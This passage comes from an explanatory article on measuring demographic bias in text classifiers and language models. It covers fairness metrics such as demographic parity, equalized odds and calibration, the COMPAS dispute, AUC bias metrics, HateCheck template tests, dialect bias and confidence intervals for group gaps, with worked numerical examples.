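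This instability can affect one group more than another. In the toxicity example, harmless comments from the second group are 57% more concentrated around the threshold that flags 5% of the first group, so their classifications are more likely to change with the seed.

Wang and Russakovsky write that random seeds have relatively little effect on accuracy but seem to have more effect on fairness, and they recommend reporting the range of results across several runs. Their own experiments used images, so they don't show how large the effect is in text classifiers. Still, a gap between groups in a single run may be partly due to chance.

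### Are two-way decisions especially vulnerable?

Bias also appears in outputs that aren't binary. The occupation classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues had gaps between men and women across 28 classes. Rankings are affected too, since a tiny difference in score can put one applicant above another. An employer who interviews only the top 5% also applies a threshold to the ranking.

A lack of relevant evidence can also expose a bias when answers are graded rather than yes or no. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models assign priorities to emergency calls on a graded scale, while varying the religious appearance, gender or race of the people involved. Six of the 15 pairs of scenarios showed almost no difference in any model. The bias was concentrated in calls with no signs of a threat.

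Few experiments compare forced two-way answers with graded answers on the same inputs, and the closest ones use prompted models, not fine-tuned classifiers. Huang's experiment makes the most direct comparison. When models rated the same dilemmas on numerical scales, their ratings typically differed by only 0.14 between equivalent wordings, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the pulls in the two-way answers reached about 0.9. The models also made clear decisions in 97.5% of their free-text answers, and these agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The problem therefore seems to come more from the yes-or-no format than from having to decide. But Huang studied sensitivity to wording, not differences between groups.

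Asking GPT-4o for graded ratings instead of two-way choices did not remove its bias in judging faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) asked the model which of two people looked more competent or incompetent. Its choices matched the usual human prejudice 87.8% of the time. When it rated faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, the features that people associate with competence explained 81% of the variation in its ratings.

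In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put 360 questions about gender stereotypes to three small models. The models chose from fixed options, rated their agreement with statements, or answered freely. Fixed options produced the strongest and most consistent stereotyping. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with fixed options and the least biased in free text.

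The fixed options behind these results included "undetermined", so the test was not strictly two-way. The average ratings on unclear questions were near zero partly because strong ratings for and against stereotypes cancelled out. In free text, the models avoided answering more often, which lowers the measured bias, but the association may be just as strong.

### Choosing between people and declining to choose

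A yes-or-no question about one person can hide a bias that a choice between two people reveals. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school that needs a maths teacher. A model can decide whether the school should hire Mary, or it can choose between Mary and James. On a set of similar favourable decisions, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman over the man about 89% of the time. When it considered each person separately, it said "yes" to women and men almost equally often.

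The position of the threshold could explain this. If Mary's logit is 3.2 and James's is 3.0, both are far above a threshold of 0 and get a "yes". A choice between them depends only on the difference of 0.2. Marcuzzi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of question when the text contained enough information to determine the answer.

They also tried adding the option "Prefer not to answer", and concluded that it had only a marginal effect on the models' preferences. The effect seems larger in their figures for one benchmark of gender stereotypes. Among answers that chose one of the two people, the lean towards the stereotype fell by at least five percentage points for nine of the ten models. Llama's fell from 26.0 to 14.4 points, and it declined to choose 92.6% of the time, so its lean across all answers was only about 1 point.

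The option did not help on another benchmark, which compares stereotypical sentences with their opposites. Llama declined only 2.2% of the time, and its lean stayed at about 61 points. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of links between places and gender, found that models avoided gendered answers when offered a "neither" option, but that the gendered answers they still gave largely matched their two-way answers. It concluded that two-way questions reveal bias but do not create it. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) similarly found that removing "Unknown" as an answer brought out strong response patterns for race and social class. These patterns changed little between two versions of the prompt.

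The distinction between revealing and creating bias may matter less to people affected by a decision, because an association that stays hidden while a model declines to answer can do harm once the model has to choose. But forcing a model to answer does not always produce a measurable difference between groups. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) pressed models to rate a patient's pain from a transcript that contained no useful evidence, and changed only the patient's described background. It detected no demographic bias, and GPT-5.2 gave every patient the same unfounded score. However, only four models gave enough scores for a meaningful test.

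Two-way decisions are also easier to check because they have only four combinations of true and predicted answers for each group, compared with 784 for a classifier with 28 occupations. Zhao and colleagues noted that the effects of unbalanced data are easier to detect and fix in simple tasks. But answers alone do not show how strong a bias is. In an example from Patel and colleagues, one model assigns three options probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.32, and another assigns them 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. Both models choose the second option, so an auditor needs the probabilities to tell a near-tie from a strong preference.

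## Measuring error rates by group

Counting the four outcomes of a binary decision separately for each group lets evaluators compare a classifier's errors across groups. Suppose a classifier reads 2,000 job applications, 1,000 from each of groups A and B, and recommends some of the applicants. A careful review then determines which applicants were qualified.

| | Qualified, recommended | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, recommended | Unqualified, rejected |
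|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 |

Whether this classifier looks fair depends on which of the counts one compares.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(yes) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Equal opportunity | P(yes, given qualified), the true positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
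| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and P(yes, given unqualified), the false positive rate | 80% and 100/500 = 20% | 80% and 40/800 = 5% |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified, given yes) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |

The classifier satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity and fails the other two.

Demographic parity detects any group that receives favourable decisions at a lower rate. It doesn't require true labels, so it still works where labels are missing or biased. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to it. First, an employer could pass the test by picking the best applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it picked the same percentage of each. Second, if the share of qualified members differs between groups, a perfect classifier fails the test. In the example,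 a perfect classifier would recommend 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the same rates as the flawed one.

The four-fifths rule, from US employment law, turns the same comparison into a ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. Group B's ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the 0.8 rule has become a general convention in fairness research, well beyond employment. It has the same weaknesses as demographic parity, and its result also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. A classifier that accepts 90% of one group and 75% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the second group 2.5 times as often.

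Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives. Equal opportunity is violated when a classifier overlooks qualified members of one group more often than those of another. It does not account for false positives, which may not matter much to job applicants but matter a great deal when "yes" means that a filter deletes a comment. Equalized odds accounts for both false negatives and false positives.

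Both measures rely on the true answers, so the biased test labels described earlier can make an unfair classifier look fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 result by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the team still found a disparity of about 10% when it used data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications.

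Error rates can also differ between groups when a classifier treats similar people the same way. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs 10%. Suppose a classifier doesn't use group membership and predicts that every professional will reoffend and no amateur will. If professionals make up ten elevenths of one group and one eleventh of another, the base rates are 83% and 17%, and the false positive rates are 53% and 1%. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself identify the cause.

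Calibration within groups concerns scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that for every score s and every group,

P(truly positive | score = s, group) = s

Checking calibration by group detects a score that means one thing for group A and another for group B, which matters when a person uses the score to make a decision. Suppose all the recommended applicants in the example scored 0.8, while the rejected ones scored 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. These scores are calibrated, since 100 of the 500 rejected applicants in group A were qualified, and 40 of the 800 in group B. But a calibrated score may not distinguish between individuals in the same group. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2 is also calibrated, and a threshold of 0.3 would then accept everyone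 in group A and nobody in group B.

### Comparing scores without a threshold

Selection and error rates hold for one threshold only, and different users of a classifier may choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore built their measures on the area under the curve, or AUC. For a toxicity classifier, this is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. They calculate it in three ways for each identity group:

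- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier has trouble telling them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments from the rest of the data. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments from the rest. A low value warns of false negatives.

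Borkan and colleagues used these metrics to test two versions of Perspective on 77,000 sentences made from templates. For sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. This means that a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy within the group would not have revealed this, because the classifier ranked the group's own sentences almost perfectly. The BPSN AUC was 0.91 in a later version, which Jigsaw had trained with additional data to reduce the bias.

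Another measure, the average equality gap, compares harmless comments that mention a group with harmless comments from the rest of the data. It is the probability that a comment from the first set scores higher than one from the second, minus one half, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the maximum. For "gay", the BPSN AUC improved from 0.57 to 0.84 between the two versions, but the gap only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. The later version ranked most harmless comments containing "gay" below toxic comments from the rest of the data, but still above nearly all other harmless comments.

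The AUC measures are suitable for real data because they do not change when one group's comments are toxic more often. In a collection of 1.8 million real comments, 8% were toxic overall, compared with 28% of those mentioning homosexuality. Testing on these comments revealed more bias than testing on the template sentences. Perspective's improvement was mostly limited to comments under 100 characters.

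Two groups can have similarly high AUCs but meaningfully different error rates at the threshold in use. In the earlier example, the filter's logits averaged 0 for the first group's harmless comments and 0.3 for the second group's. If toxic comments average 4, the AUCs for separating each group's harmless comments from toxic ones are 0.998 and 0.996. But the threshold that flags 5% of the first group's harmless comments flags 8.9% of the second group's.

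### Why the measures conflict

The job classifier had equal true positive rates (TPR) and equal shares of correct recommendations, but unequal false positive rates (FPR). With those base rates, no classifier could have done otherwise. If a share p of a group is truly positive, its true positives make up TPR × p of the group and its false positives FPR × (1 − p). Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive answers that are right. The ratio of false to true positives is then (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to show the conflict:

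FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, group A's base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and group B's base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If an employer required a false positive rate of 20% for both groups and kept TPR at 0.8, it would have to recommend 160 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 40. Only half of the recommendations in group B would then be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

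This arithmetic was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were true. In these data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so a tool that satisfied Northpointe's measure could not also have satisfied ProPublica's. This result takes the recorded base rates as given, but if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, part of the recorded difference is an error.

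Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within groups, equal average scores for the truly positive members of both groups, and equal average scores for the truly negative members. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the job example, the calibrated scores of qualified applicants have similar averages, 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B, but those of unqualified applicants average 0.32 in group A and 0.09 in group B.

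Demographic parity conflicts less strictly with predictive parity. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that both can hold if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. When the base rates are close, the true positive rates need to differ only slightly. In the job example the gap would be large, because even if the classifier recommended every qualified applicant from group B, it could recommend only 40% of those in group A.

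### How much the conflict matters in practice

One answer to these results is that a classifier doesn't need to satisfy every measure at once, because different mistakes harm different people. If a filter deletes comments, comparing false positive rates shows which groups lose a larger share of their harmless comments. If a classifier selects people for interviews, comparing true positive rates shows which groups have more of their qualified applicants overlooked. When a person interprets the score, calibration matters most. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. This answer works less well when the parties disagree about whose harm counts, as they did over COMPAS.

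More accurate predictions also reduce the conflict, and Hardt and colleagues note that they make equalized odds easier to satisfy. If PPV and TPR in the job example rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to 5% and 1.25%, and the difference between them from 15 percentage points to less than 4. An unqualified applicant in group A would still be four times as likely to get through as one in group B, however, because when PPV and TPR are each equal across the groups, the ratio of the false positive rates depends only on the base rates.

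Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that the impossibility results assume exact equality, which practitioners rarely require. They found that if small differences are allowed, many models can satisfy three supposedly incompatible measures even when base rates differ moderately. Their experiments on five real datasets confirmed this.

A calculation with the COMPAS base rates makes their point plausible. If PPV and TPR were 0.65 in each group, the false positive rates would be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. If instead TPR were 0.625 and PPV 0.675 for Black defendants, and the reverse for white defendants, the false positive rates would be 31% and 26%. Allowing a five-point difference in each measure cuts the gap from 14 points to about 5. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that the conflict persists under approximate equality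 too, but their result concerns tolerances shrinking towards zero. Whether five points is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake does, and if the base rates were 50% and 20%, that tolerance would not be enough to bring the false positive rates this close.

### Bias that disappears in the total

An average over many uses of a classifier can hide unequal treatment in each of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. The company's models scored how applicants played online games, not anything they wrote, so the results are not evidence about language models. But the last step was the same as in a text classifier, with a threshold of 0.5 separating "recommend" from "do not recommend".

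Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, so there was no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as US guidelines do. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8, the difference was statistically significant and at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. These positions were popular and received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the share was 14.74%.

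Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, illustrates how this can happen with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. As an invented example, suppose the tool recommends 80% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers to both jobs, the tool recommends 55% of each group overall, so the impact ratio is 1, although the ratio for finance is 0.5. The same could happen when a company tests a toxicity filter on comments from many websites at once.

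Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because most applicants had not stated their race. They also had no independent information about which applicants were qualified, so they could compare selection rates but not true positive rates. Adverse impact under the rule can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

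The records also show that some people were rejected for every position they applied to, a harm that no comparison between groups would detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, roughly 3% of these people would be rejected all four times (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but this is only about 21 of 522 people.

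Pymetrics probably rejected some people repeatedly because it reused each person's game results for 330 days and its models weighed those results in similar ways. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Some of the people pymetrics repeatedly rejected may have been unsuited to the jobs, but the data cannot show whether they were. When many employers share one classifier, though, it can make the same mistake about a person at every one of them.

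### Language models judging toxicity

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, list the accuracy and demographic parity gap of 56 language models that classified comments as toxic or not. Of the 2,000 comments, 1,000 mentioned Black people and 1,000 mentioned white people. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the percentages of comments in each set that a model called toxic. It ranged from 0 to 76.1 percentage points, with a median of about 7, and exceeded 20 points in 14 models. The figures don't show which set a model flagged more often.

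The models with the smallest gaps were often the least useful. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, a program that never answered "toxic" would have an accuracy of 70.6% and a gap of 0. Four models had those results, and only six of the 56 were more accurate. OPT-66B had an accuracy of 29.5% and a gap of 0.2 points, about the same as calling every comment toxic. Llama 2 7B was among the most accurate, at 72.0%, but had a gap of 23.1 points. Anyone who chose a model by its gap alone might choose one that did no better than giving every comment the same label. Kher and colleagues avoid this by weighing the gap against accuracy.

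Expecting a fair classifier to show a small gap between groups on these comments is right only if comments about both groups are toxic equally often. Comparing false positive rates would have been more informative. All 56 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Törnberg's dialect test, described earlier, included newer models, but it compared ways of writing rather than the groups being written about.

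Kher and colleagues also tested 16 open models, some of them newer, on the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The occupations the models predicted for men and women differed by 13 to 29 points. A gap of zero would be wrong here, because the men and women in the data have different occupations.

### Detectors of machine-written text

The false positive rate is the obvious measure for a program that decides whether a person or a machine wrote an essay, since each false positive may lead to an accusation of cheating. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven such detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61.3% of these essays to a machine, but they correctly classified nearly all of a comparison set by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording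 as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

A larger test, by Yang Jiang and colleagues in 2024, instead found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. They built detectors with essays from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of essay, by writers from many countries. The bias is therefore avoidable, but a general-purpose detector that a teacher applies to homework may still be biased.

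### How certain is a gap?

A measured rate is an estimate, and for a small group it can be far from the true value. For n cases and a measured rate r, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If a filter flags 200 of 2,000 harmless comments, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is 10% ± 1.3 points. If it flags 2 of 20, the same formula gives 10% ± 13 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives about 3% to 30%. Even a filter that flags none of 30 harmless comments could have a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

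For a difference between two groups, the uncertainties combine:

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

The test of 56 models used 1,000 comments per group. At error rates near 30%, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points in one of these models could be due to chance.

Checking many groups raises the number of false alarms. If a classifier treats 20 groups identically and a developer compares each with the average at the usual 5% significance level, about one comparison will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this. Without the correction, they would have found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions instead of 10.6%.

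It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a real gap. A developer needs about 430 harmless comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%. True positive rates are harder to measure because toxic comments are rarer. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments, but only about 294 of them are both toxic and labelled as mentioning heterosexual people. If a classifier catches 80% of those, the margin of error for its true positive rate is nearly 5 percentage points either way.

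## Testing a classifier by changing one detail

A comparison of error rates by group uses different texts for each group. Comments about one religion may be longer or angrier than comments about another, so a gap in false positives doesn't prove that the religion's name caused it. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because the two inputs differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer, like the country in the sentences about films shot in France and Afghanistan.

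To make such pairs, a tester writes a template, such as "I live with two [group]", and fills the gap with different groups or names. The correct answer, here "not hateful", must be the same for every version. The tester then runs all the versions through the classifier and records how far the score moves and whether the answer changes. For n pairs with scores p and p′,

average shift = (1/n) × sum of [logit(p′) − logit(p)]

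flip rate = (number of pairs with different answers) / n

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives these scores to three pairs of job applications:

| Pair | Score with name A | Score with name B | Change in logit | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −1.21 | No |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.16 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.16 | Yes |

The first pair has by far the largest change in score, but both scores are well above the threshold, so a flip rate doesn't count it. The change would matter to an employer who set the threshold at 0.9. The changes in the other two pairs are small but reverse the answer. They do so in opposite directions, so each name gets two acceptances and comparing selection rates would show no difference.

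### Names and family members in 219 systems

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran an early large test of this kind in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and filled them with typically African American or European American first names, or with pairs such as "my mother" and "my father". This produced 8,640 sentences. Fifty teams had entered 219 systems in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The teams ran the sentences through their systems without knowing what the sentences were for.

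Depending on the emotion, about 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to one gender, and 76% to 92% to one race. For overall sentiment, 29 of 36 systems rated sentences with African American names as less positive, while four rated them as more positive. A simple system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets also had small biases, so those tweets were one source of the bias.

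In the systems with a consistent bias, the average difference was at most 0.03, though one pair of sentences in one system differed by 0.34. A system without a consistent bias could still be unstable. For anger, the 12 systems with no significant gender difference had average changes of about 0.04 in each direction, which cancelled out. These changes were roughly twice as large as those in the systems that favoured one gender.

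### Disability terms

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, applied the method to four sentiment tools and two versions of Toxic-BERT, a toxicity classifier. They built 1,920 sentences from ten templates, some with disability terms and some with other adjectives or none. TextBlob, one of the sentiment tools, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.5.

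They reported significant bias in all six tools, but the evidence is stronger for some tools than for others. Adding a common disability term such as "deaf" or "autistic" lowered the score from a DistilBERT classifier by 0.15 on average, while adding an ordinary adjective such as "new" or "big" lowered it by 0.05. The score from Google's tool fell by at most 0.04 with disability terms and 0.05 with ordinary adjectives, so the tool seems to have reacted to any added adjective.

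Their measure of changed labels, the Jaccard distance, is also easy to misread because it counts only sentences that received a given label before or after the swap. Suppose a tool marks 10 of 100 sentences toxic before the swap and 10 afterwards, with 5 in common. Ten answers have flipped, so the flip rate is 10%, but the Jaccard distance is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. This could explain why Toxic-BERT had distances of 0.82 to 0.93 although its average score moved by at most 0.10.

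Venkit and colleagues also replaced the words "disability" and "disabled" in real Reddit and Twitter posts. The original Toxic-BERT gave these posts an average toxicity of 0.48 with common disability terms and 0.08 with terms such as "non-disabled". Srinath told Fetzer (2023), in *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*, that the bias therefore came mainly from the models, not the conversations.

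### HateCheck

Sentiment tests like these often have no agreed correct score. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test of hate speech detectors in which every sentence has a clear label. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 small tests of things that detectors get wrong. Eighteen cover kinds of hateful expression, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Five trained annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with its label, the team removed it along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

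HateCheck includes 421 templates that each have a version for each of seven groups. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two BERT models and Jigsaw's Perspective on these versions. The HateCheck team had fine-tuned the BERT models on the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied.

| Group named | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
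| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The two BERT models have the same design and pre-training, but one did poorly on sentences about women and the other on sentences about disabled people, which suggests that the fine-tuning data caused the difference. Perspective treated the groups almost equally, but it was right on only 3.8% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die". A fourth system, SiftNinja, was also fairly even, at 23% to 28% for every group, because it rarely labeled anything hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten languages.

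### The same templates in 2026

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck to test four recent language models from Chinese companies. They prompted each model to label a text "hateful" or "non-hateful" and to give a confidence score and a short reason. Because they did not fine-tune the models, the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned classifiers.

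All four models did well overall, but changing only the group named could change the verdict. The second column of figures gives the share of the 325 hateful templates for which a model's seven verdicts were not all the same. The last column gives the excess miss rate for women, which is how much more often a model missed a hateful sentence about women than, on average, the same sentence about the other six groups.

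| Model | Balanced accuracy | Templates with mixed verdicts | Excess miss rate for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

The most consistent model had the lowest accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would not have picked it. The share of mixed templates is higher than a flip rate for pairs would be, because when one of seven versions gets a different verdict, only 6 of the 21 possible pairs disagree. If every mixed template were like this, Hy4's 10.5% would correspond to a flip rate of 3% for pairs.

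Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%, which implies that it missed about 1.5% for the other groups. It labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as non-hateful, describing it as personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. Its stated reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates it got wrong for women and right for at least one other group. However, a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer.

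A few of these swaps arguably change the meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to somebody, so a threat against "that woman" may not be about her sex, whereas a threat against "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. This cannot explain all the misses, since Hy4 also labeled "Women are just so sickening" non-hateful.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the gap. Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points. For immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list by name, it rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

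Comparing identical templates can also show that a gap between groups is partly caused by the test itself. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess was 3.6 points.

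Wang and Song conclude that the weakness is structural because it has persisted since the early BERT classifiers. The results support this less strongly than the wording suggests. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection had accuracy about 36 points lower for women than for the other groups on the same 421 templates, while MiniMax had almost no gap.

### Yes-or-no decisions and ordinary rewording

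Decisions about people may have no agreed right answer, but a tester can still require the same answer for everyone with the same qualifications. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 scenarios, such as whether to offer somebody a job, a loan or a visa, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts. Then they measured how much each attribute changed the logit of "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man. A shift of +1 would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.73.

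Anthropic's Claude 2.0, a prompted model, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and was less favourable to people over 60. Race and gender had much smaller effects when implied by names than when stated in the prompt. The bias stayed largely in the same direction when the team rewrote the scenarios in other styles, though emotional wording made it stronger.

The effect of changing one detail needs to be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording, because a model may react to almost any change in a text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that switching the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers. Paraphrasing a sentence, which should not have affected the answers, changed 14.1%. When they ran Anthropic's scenarios on two Llama models, describing the person as Black raised the larger model's logit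 for "yes" by 1.00. Yet none of the 14 effects they tested was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words.

This doesn't refute the findings for Claude 2.0, which is a different model, and a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which would make it too strict a baseline. The direction of the changes in scores also matters, because random reactions to wording should partly cancel over many cases, while a bias shifts them the same way each time. Yang and colleagues also took real biographies of professors and nurses and swapped every gendered word. Making a biography female lowered the logit for "professor" by about 0.5 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because most scores were far from the threshold.

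The order of the answer options can affect a model's decision more than the demographic group does. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 12 models on questions about stereotypes, including several fine-tuned to return a decision instead of text. Swapping the first two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. The highest figure came from a general model without such fine-tuning, and most of the decision models stayed below 10%. The paper also describes two earlier audits of the same commercial model. One switched pronouns and found that the model's verdicts shifted. The other found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, a result its author attributed partly to the model's preference for the first option. A tester should therefore run each pair with the options in both orders.

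### Dialect

A tester can also change a text's dialect but keep its meaning. Hofmann and colleagues did this in 2024 with matched tweets in standard American English and African American English. They found that language models asked to make hypothetical decisions were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death, according to an abstract reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew when a model compared the two versions of a tweet.

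Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties. They took 260 sentences in four versions and presented each as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Ten open models then gave a probability to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". For each adjective, the researchers calculated

q = (log-probability after the dialect version) − (log-probability after the standard American version)

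For negative adjectives, q averaged +0.154 for African American English and +0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin, meaning these words were about 17% and 13% more likely. The average was −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English, a prestigious variety. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, hostility to Nigerians cannot by itself explain the difference.

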